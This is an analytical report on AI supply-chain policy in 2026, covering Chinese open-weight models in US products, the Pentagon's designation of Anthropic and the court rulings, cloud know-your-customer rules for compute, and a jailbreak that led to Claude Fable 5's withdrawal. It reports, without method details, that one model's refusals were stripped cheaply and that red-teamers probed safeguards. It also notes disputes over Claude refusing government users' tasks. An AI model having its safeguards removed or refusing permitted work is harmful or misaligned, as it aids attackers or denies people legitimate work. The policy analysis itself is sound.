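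The chairs examined three companies, none of which they appear to accuse of breaking the law.

| Company | Use of Chinese models | Why it matters for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls | The models run on US servers, and Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing |
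| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | One would take up to six months to replace, most others almost no time |
| Anysphere | Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, began as a model from Moonshot | The public learned this only after an outside developer worked it out |

Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use the models, because they can do so without paying the makers. The chairs cited download counts instead. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year. Download counts are also a rough measure, since an engineer may download a model many times without putting it into a product, or download it once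 and serve millions of people.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash's answers suggest that a company can replace most of these models far faster than a carrier can replace the equipment on its towers. The chairs are more convincing when they argue that the models are hard to trace, since a company can download a model, retrain it and sell it under another name, as Anysphere did, while a radio on a tower can be found by inspection.

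In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs also conceded that companies may choose the models for their lower costs and greater customization. At the time of the chairs' report, the best American open-weight model was tenth in the independent ranking they used, behind six Chinese ones.

They made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The US government would support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It would also create a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, a company buying Cursor would have known about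 Moonshot's contribution without waiting for someone to discover it.

These proposals mainly restrict buyers and leave Amazon and Microsoft free to sell the models to everyone else. The government had already taken this approach with DeepSeek. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order that became public in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, although they can request exceptions. It exempts national security systems.

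The order also covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek's technology. If a contractor built a document search tool on the DeepSeek model in Foundry, an agency would probably have to remove the tool even though Microsoft ran the model in the United States. The isolation defense therefore did not satisfy the government, at least for its own civilian systems. The order does not stop private businesses from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026), so it gives Microsoft no legal reason to stop offering them the model.

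### What delisting achieves

If Microsoft delisted a closed model such as Grok, customers would have to move to another host or to xAI itself. Some would not bother, because that would require a new contract and perhaps a new security review. xAI would lose sales and some of the respectability that comes with a place in Microsoft's catalog. Customers have no copy of a closed model to fall back on, so delisting can remove the capability altogether, but only if the developer and all its hosts stop selling it. This happened when the government's order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

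Open-weight models, such as Airbnb's customized Qwen, would survive even that. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

A catalog is a poor chokepoint against skilled attackers. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report described the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, as able to build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The model normally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but someone reduced that to between 3 and 6 percent with an estimated $4,400 of computing. The chairs also cited public reports that a hacker had used a DeepSeek model with a Chinese-made tool to break into South Korean banks in the fall of 2026. Someone with the skill to remove a model's refusals or break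 into a bank this way probably doesn't need a model that Microsoft manages and monitors.

Delisting would have more effect on ordinary businesses, many of which choose whatever is easy to buy. Delisting could protect them from faults that filters may miss. For example, researchers cited in the House report found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A business would avoid this problem if it switched to a sounder model, but not if it kept using the same model on its own servers.

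Businesses in the second group could end up less safe. On Foundry, DeepSeek's models come with content filters, and Microsoft can cut off a customer it catches misusing them. A company that downloads the same model has to provide its own safeguards, and Microsoft can no longer see how the company uses it. For an open-weight model with moderate faults, keeping it in the catalog with filters that customers can't easily turn off is probably safer than removing it. The case for removal is stronger when the model has a hidden fault that filters can't catch, or when most of its customers would switch to something better.

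## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the clouds' response

In early 2026 the US Defense Department (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Microsoft, which had kept selling DeepSeek's models despite their weak safeguards, came under pressure to drop Anthropic because its limits were too strict for the military. Amazon, Microsoft and Google then had to work out how much of their business with Anthropic the blacklisting covered.

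### The two forbidden uses

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove every restriction on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

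In *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic objected to the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because it did not think current models were reliable enough, and to their use in mass domestic surveillance because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon answered that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*.

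The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, because a commander can't stop an operation to argue with a supplier about a contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

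Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits. Once it had supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. That left it with even less control than it has on Bedrock, where it can at least ask Amazon to suspend a customer. The limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word or on someone reporting a violation.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

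### What a supply chain risk is

In 2010 Congress worried that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. It gave the defense secretary the power to exclude suppliers from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or commanding forces. Under the law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage such a system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise tamper with it to spy on it or disrupt it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". According to Anthropic, the government had never publicly applied the supply chain risk designation to an American company before.

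The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Lin found nothing in the record showing which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

Hegseth also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge exclusions under that act in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic fought two cases in two courts.

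According to *Amazon, Google And Microsoft Keep Anthropic AI For Clients* (Haider, 2026), the formal designation required contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

### Three versions of the ban

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X in much broader terms than the law allowed. The official documents that followed were narrower but not entirely consistent with each other.

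| Statement | Date in 2026 | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | February 27 | All commercial activity with Anthropic by any company that does business with the military |
| Formal letter to Anthropic | Received March 4 | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems |
| Memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer | March 5 | Anthropic's products on all Pentagon systems, and under all its contracts with defense companies |

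For several days, the post was the only information companies had. Defense One (2026) wrote that nobody knew whether it would lead to a legal designation or was a negotiating tactic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* noted that private firms had already begun to move away from Anthropic's tools.

After the letter arrived, Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers using Claude as "a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. On this reading, a company that makes navigation equipment for both fighter jets and airliners could use Claude on the airliner version but not on the fighter contract. Pentagon regulations also exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally, so the company's payroll office could presumably keep Claude too. How the restriction should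 apply to code used in both products is less clear.

### What the hosts kept selling

Microsoft responded first, saying on March 5 that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay in Microsoft 365, GitHub and Foundry for every customer except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon followed on March 6. Google kept Claude on Vertex AI, and Amazon kept it on Bedrock and in its government cloud, GovCloud. All three companies gave their positions to CNBC through spokespeople, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. None of them published a statement or a legal analysis.

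Amazon also helped carry out the ban. On March 10 a spokesperson said AWS was helping customers move Pentagon workloads from Claude to other models on its cloud (Lamba, 2026, *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*). Amazon could therefore comply with the Pentagon and keep those customers' business.

The hosts worded their limits on Claude's use slightly differently. AWS told customers they could use Claude for "all their workloads not associated with the Department of War", according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. "Associated with" could cover more than Amodei's "direct part of", including the shared code in the navigation example. Microsoft referred to "non-defense related projects", which might also exclude work for a foreign military.

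Customers probably had to do most of the sorting between Pentagon work and other work themselves. AWS knows which company owns an account, but it can't easily tell which contract an engineer is working on. If a contractor got this wrong, the contractor, not AWS, would have given the Pentagon a false certificate.

Trump's order applied directly to federal agencies, so keeping Claude in GovCloud did not guarantee that they could go on using it. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day. The Treasury and State Departments also cut off Claude.

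The Pentagon itself took longer to stop using Claude. The Decoder cited a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in its attack on Iran after the designation. The information officer's memo allowed 180 days for removal, a period that ended around September 1. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the department still had some classified work to move.

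### If the hosts had followed the post

All three hosts sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's post applied to each of them. Taken literally, "any commercial activity with Anthropic" includes selling Claude, renting computers to Anthropic and buying Claude for the hosts' own programmers.

More than 100,000 customers use Claude through Bedrock, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic brings native Claude platform into AWS accounts*. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all dropped Claude, an insurance company that used it through Bedrock to summarize claims would have had to buy it from Anthropic directly.

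But Anthropic also needs the cloud hosts' machines to serve its direct customers. It uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. If it had lost those and the computing power it rents elsewhere, it might have had to ration or suspend its own service. The damage could have been wider than in June, when an export-control order led Anthropic to take only its newest models offline.

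heise online's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position* suggested that the cloud hosts wanted to reassure customers partly because they too faced heavy losses if those customers switched platforms. But guessing wrong in Anthropic's favor could have endangered the hosts' Pentagon contracts.

Lockheed Martin, a weapons maker that depends heavily on the Pentagon, instead announced that it would follow Trump's and the Pentagon's direction and look for other models. It expected little disruption because it did not rely on any single supplier. Hegseth's post could therefore change companies' behavior even if it had no legal force.

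### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction barring the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the formal letter. She found that the broad directive had "no legal effect", according to Law & Crime's *Pete Hegseth ran right into 'classic' violation of Constitution with 'Orwellian' directive*. It was unclear whether her injunction also covered the designation under the 2018 law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense that some lawyers thought only the D.C. Circuit could block that designation.

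On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to do so while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The harm was probably contained in part because the cloud platforms had kept selling Claude to everyone else.

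On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She called the broad ban a "secondary boycott" and held that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that the company met the definition of a supply chain risk.

The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August it had largely abandoned this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the Pentagon's own conduct undermined even that argument, because on March 4 Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

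The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. That law covers attempts to "manipulate" a system, and the majority read the word neutrally, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

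The built-in restrictions support the Pentagon's case better than the theory that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, because a model can refuse a task even when its developer has no access to it. In Lin's court, the government repeatedly cited an incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security customers, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

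In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, agreed with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of uncertainty for every technology company that sells to the military.

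For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but it may not make its contractors boycott Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

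Contractors may follow the broad version anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, Blank Rome attorneys advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that no engineer used it on the wrong project.

### Who settled the reach of the ban

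The hosts arguably protected Anthropic's right to set safety terms by continuing to serve it. Nearly four weeks passed between Hegseth's post and Lin's injunction. If the hosts had cut Anthropic off in that time, it might have had to give up its two limits to stay in business, and a later court victory would have come too late. Instead, Anthropic could refuse the government's demand and lose only one group of customers.

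However, the hosts protected Anthropic's business, not its limits on surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon could use another developer's model for the same work, and Amazon was helping it switch. Any such limits now depend on what those other developers negotiated. OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the blacklisting, said it had sought similar protections but later had to amend its agreements.

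In practice, three companies' lawyers decided how far a national security measure reached, which is also uncomfortable. All three companies earned money from Claude, and Amazon alone had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Customers could not check the legal reasoning because the companies did not publish it. Lockheed, which had no Claude sales to protect, dropped the model after the same announcements.

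This objection is weaker than it seems. Every contractor had to interpret the ban, and the hosts' interpretation was sound because it fitted the statute and the formal letter. Lin later agreed that the law did not support anything broader. The Pentagon could also have corrected the hosts publicly if it thought they were wrong. The hosts should still have published their analysis to help smaller contractors that couldn't afford a similar review.

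Other developers can't count on the same protection, because the hosts' commercial interests in this case happened to align with the correct reading of the law. A host would have much less reason to risk its Pentagon contracts for a small developer whose model brings in little revenue. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would add to that risk if it stands. Microsoft enforced a ban on mass surveillance against Israel's defense ministry in 2025. Under the majority's definition, a host that tried to enforce the same rule against the Pentagon could itself count as a supply chain risk.

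## US rules that make cloud providers check their customers

In the Pentagon dispute, Amazon, Microsoft and Google interpreted the scope of a government ban on their own. Since 2023, researchers, the US Commerce Department and California's legislature have tried to give cloud companies more definite duties, mainly to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Only one of the resulting rules is in force. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and works through chip shipments.

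### Borrowing from the banks

In 2023, no US law made cloud companies verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced AI chips. Export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but those companies could still use the chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing this gap by having cloud companies check their customers as banks do. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious ones, partly because they see payments that the police don't. Cloud companies likewise see who is buying enough computing power to train an advanced model.

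The scheme would mainly cover cloud companies, though Egan and Heim allowed for including technology companies that train models on their own chips. Whether a customer's job triggered the scheme would depend on the total number of operations it performed. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out this number from a customer's bill. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

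For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect identifying information, look for signs of fraud and keep records. If a customer matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile, the provider would report them to the government, which could require the provider to deny them access. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

Egan and Heim argued that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, because a provider can cut off a renter at any time, while the United States can't recall an exported chip. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they expected to cost American companies business and push China toward its own technology.

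The comparison with banks is limited because a payment record at least shows where the money went, while a bill for chip-hours shows only how much computing the customer used.

### Three attempts that came to nothing

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its real owners. They would also have had to report to the department when a foreign customer's job could train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The rule would have let the department restrict or ban service to particular foreign customers or countries.

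The identity checks applied regardless of how much computing power a customer used, so they were much broader than what Egan and Heim had proposed. A foreign student renting one small server would have had to go through the checks.

The department took comments until April 2024 but appears never to have issued a final version. The training reports were based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order from Trump's first term, so the department could probably still revive them.

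California's SB 1047 approached the same problem through state law. It is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers, but it also covered anyone operating a large computing cluster. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for
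- assess whether it intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses it connected from, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down everything the customer was training or running on the cluster

The last duty went further than the Commerce proposal by requiring operators to prepare for an emergency as well as check identities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might miss dangerous smaller ones.

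The third attempt was part of the *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Biden administration's last major chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, issued it in January 2025. The rule would have restricted exports of the weights (parameters) of some advanced models. It warned cloud companies that helping most foreign companies train such a model could make them accomplices if the weights were then exported illegally. The bureau never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it was dropping it.

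### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated cloud computing as outside its control. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought the same chips without a license.

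During 2026 the bureau moved closer to regulating rentals. In January it began reviewing applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include rigorous checks by the recipient to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. In May the bureau reminded exporters that they also needed a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes. But a Chinese company could still rent chips owned by someone else.

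In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting remote access to what it calls "American Super Intelligence Technology." Although the bureau issued the rule, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect without prior public comment, but the bureau will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

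#### Who needs a license

The rule requires a license to ship advanced chips, or computers containing them, to a data center that the shipper knows will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule doesn't make renting computing power an export, so the main applicant is whoever ships the chips, such as a server maker.

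A data center operator that already has the chips needs a license if it later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats this as a new transfer. Operators that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they may find it harder to get chips later. The bureau decides applications case by case.

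"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data center would exceed the threshold with 759 H100s. The total covers a single site or several "linked" ones that share work over a network.

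Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online store, are exempt. The exemption matters to companies like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption needs to know what its customer uses them for.

#### Finding the parent company

In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company can't escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the bureau expects shippers to collect each data center's checks on who owns its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide them, the bureau presumes that the shipper knows about a Chinese customer unless the shipper resolves the doubt.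 Operators therefore have a strong reason to check their customers, because those that don't may be unable to buy chips.

The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, as with Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers. But the license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It doesn't seem to apply to a company founded in China that has moved its headquarters to Singapore and has no Chinese parent, even if many of its shareholders and engineers are Chinese.

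A Chinese company doesn't necessarily avoid the rule by renting through a middleman. The rule also applies when a customer from another country acts for the company by training models for it, taking part in that training or providing models to it.

#### An example

Suppose a Japanese cloud company runs linked data centers in Osaka and Tokyo. A software firm in Singapore rents 500 H100s in Osaka. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the firm, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The firm's ultimate parent is therefore Chinese, but the 500 chips total only 7.9 million TPP, so the rental needs no license.

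In January 2027 the firm asks for another 300 chips in Tokyo, which would bring the total to about 12.7 million TPP. If the Japanese company has no other Chinese customers, it can offer 250 chips and stay below the threshold, or apply for a license before providing all 300. If the firm only wanted the chips to recommend products in an online store, the exemption might apply.

Suppose the Japanese company provides all 300 and then orders 1,000 new chips from an American server maker, which asks to see the company's ownership checks. If the checks trace the firm to Shenzhen, the server maker knows about the Chinese parent and needs a license to ship. If they stop at the Singapore registration, the server maker should ask who owns the firm. An operator that lied could still fool a careful server maker, but it would risk losing its supply of chips if the bureau found out.

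The result is less certain if the company has two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 chips each. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while the summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies", which suggests adding the two customers' totals together. Morrison Foerster considers the counting method a key issue for companies to raise in their comments.

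#### Early effects

It is too early to tell how much the rule will slow Chinese developers, because it has been in force for less than three weeks and existing services are still within their 90-day period. The number of existing services that get licenses by February 17 should give a first indication.

Southeast Asian governments reacted cautiously. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies and did "not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia was preparing to warn data centers about companies there that the United States had separately blacklisted. It also cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia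 chips in a Malaysian data center for Alibaba. The rule's language on middlemen seems meant to catch this kind of arrangement.

### Renting chips and buying answers

These schemes mainly concern customers who rent chips, not those who pay to use a finished model on Bedrock or Foundry. Egan and Heim explicitly excluded large-scale use of models from their proposal, though they thought governments might later want to monitor it too.

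The distillation campaigns against Claude show why this gap matters. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February involved 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), and Claude used 200 billion parameters to process each token, the campaigns would have needed about 3 × 10²² operations. A cluster of 759 H100s could perform that many in about 30 hours. The token and parameter counts are assumptions, as the real figures are not public. Campaigns of this size would probably fall below a threshold high enough to spare ordinary businesses, even though Anthropic considered them a serious threat.

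The November rule mentions customers who provide models to a Chinese company. That could affect a developer that trains a model on rented chips and gives it to a Chinese client, but someone who sends Claude a prompt receives an answer, not the model. It is less clear whether a Chinese company could buy so many answers that the computing power used to produce them would count toward the 12 million.

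The rule also appears not to cover most rentals inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese company's subsidiary that rents chips in Virginia would seem to fall outside it. The January 2024 proposal would have covered that customer. Robinson notes that, under 2025 guidance, supplying computing power to train models for Chinese parties could break older export rules in some cases, but this is much narrower than a general duty to check customers.

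State AI safety laws don't require cloud providers to check their customers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it leaves out the duties SB 1047 had proposed for operators of computing clusters. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also applies only to developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google may have duties under these laws for models they train themselves, but not for selling other companies' models.

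This could delay incident reports. If someone stole Claude's weights from Amazon's servers, Amazon might notice first, but SB 53 would make Anthropic responsible for reporting the theft. Anthropic would depend on its contract with Amazon to learn of it quickly.

Congress is considering stronger measures, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some harm their models cause. None of the main provisions described in the comparison places a duty on cloud providers themselves, although a short comparison could omit one.

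A host would presumably have to stop selling a model that the government had blocked, but that would not require it to check customers or report misuse. The government's June 2026 order against two named models was also a one-time measure. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has its own rules for companies in an AI supply chain.

### Are the checks worth the cost?

Critics argue that computing thresholds quickly go out of date. The thresholds in these schemes also differ enormously. The comparison below assumes 16-bit operations and, for the training run, chips running at 40 percent of their top speed.

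| Scheme | Threshold | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order, for reports on foreign customers | A training run of 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 H100s for 100 days |
| SB 1047, for computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 H100s |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | 759 H100s |

It would take 759 H100s more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The November rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the earlier schemes, which may be reasonable because it applies only to companies from certain countries. It also adapts to faster chips because its threshold is based on performance rather than the number of chips. An operator would reach the threshold with about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

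But the rule doesn't adjust for better training methods, which let developers do more with the same computing power. Egan and Heim anticipated this problem and recommended that the government review the threshold regularly. A customer can also rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies, none of which would see the total. Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate to prevent such evasion, and suggested that the government clarify what information competition law lets providers share.

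Another concern is that customers will switch to foreign providers. The January 2024 proposal would have left this option open because it covered only American cloud companies and their resellers. The November rule is harder to avoid because it applies to the chips in data centers anywhere in the world. The bureau has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

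Chinese companies can still turn to Chinese chips under the rule, a risk Egan and Heim raised in arguing against a blanket ban. The rule could become such a ban for large customers if the bureau grants few licenses. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warned that the restrictions could also hurt Malaysian data center projects that depend on Chinese demand.

The effect on privacy depends on what the provider has to find out. Egan and Heim argue that measuring computing power requires no loss of privacy, because cloud companies already know how much each customer uses. That is convincing for a simple threshold, but the November rule also asks providers to establish who ultimately owns a customer, whether it is working for someone else and, if it claims the exemption, whether it is running a recommender system. Contracts and company records can answer some of these questions,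 but the last may require looking at what the customer does on the machines. The provider also has to keep the results, which Robinson expects regulators, auditors and litigants to seek.

Large cloud companies can afford lawyers and ownership databases more easily than small ones. Microsoft had publicly called for know-your-customer checks before Egan and Heim wrote their paper, which suggests that the company expected to be able to manage them. A high threshold protects most small providers, since few of them rent hundreds of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

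A separate part of the November rule favors American companies directly. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. The bureau considers these countries likely places for smuggling. Companies with an American parent company are exempt if the shipper files monthly reports. Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without a license if it stayed below the limit for Chinese customers, while a Malaysian competitor would need a license for every shipment.

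The bureau can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. But a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers and good records still has to wait for a license that Microsoft doesn't need. Exempting any operator that passed an independent audit of its customer checks would reduce this unfairness and reward the checking that the rule is meant to encourage.

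## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by sending Anthropic a private letter that took effect at once. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours. Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and sold Fable through Bedrock, had warned the government about Fable the day before. By contrast, the November 2026 rule on computing power applies to anyone who ships advanced chips, and it gave existing services 90 days to adjust.

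### From release to shutdown

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved customers |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak |
| June 11 to 12, overnight | At least five other companies call officials |
| June 12, 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
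| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Fable's users have lost access |
| June 26 | Commerce lets more than 100 US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable returns |

Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards by trying to break them. This testing took thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

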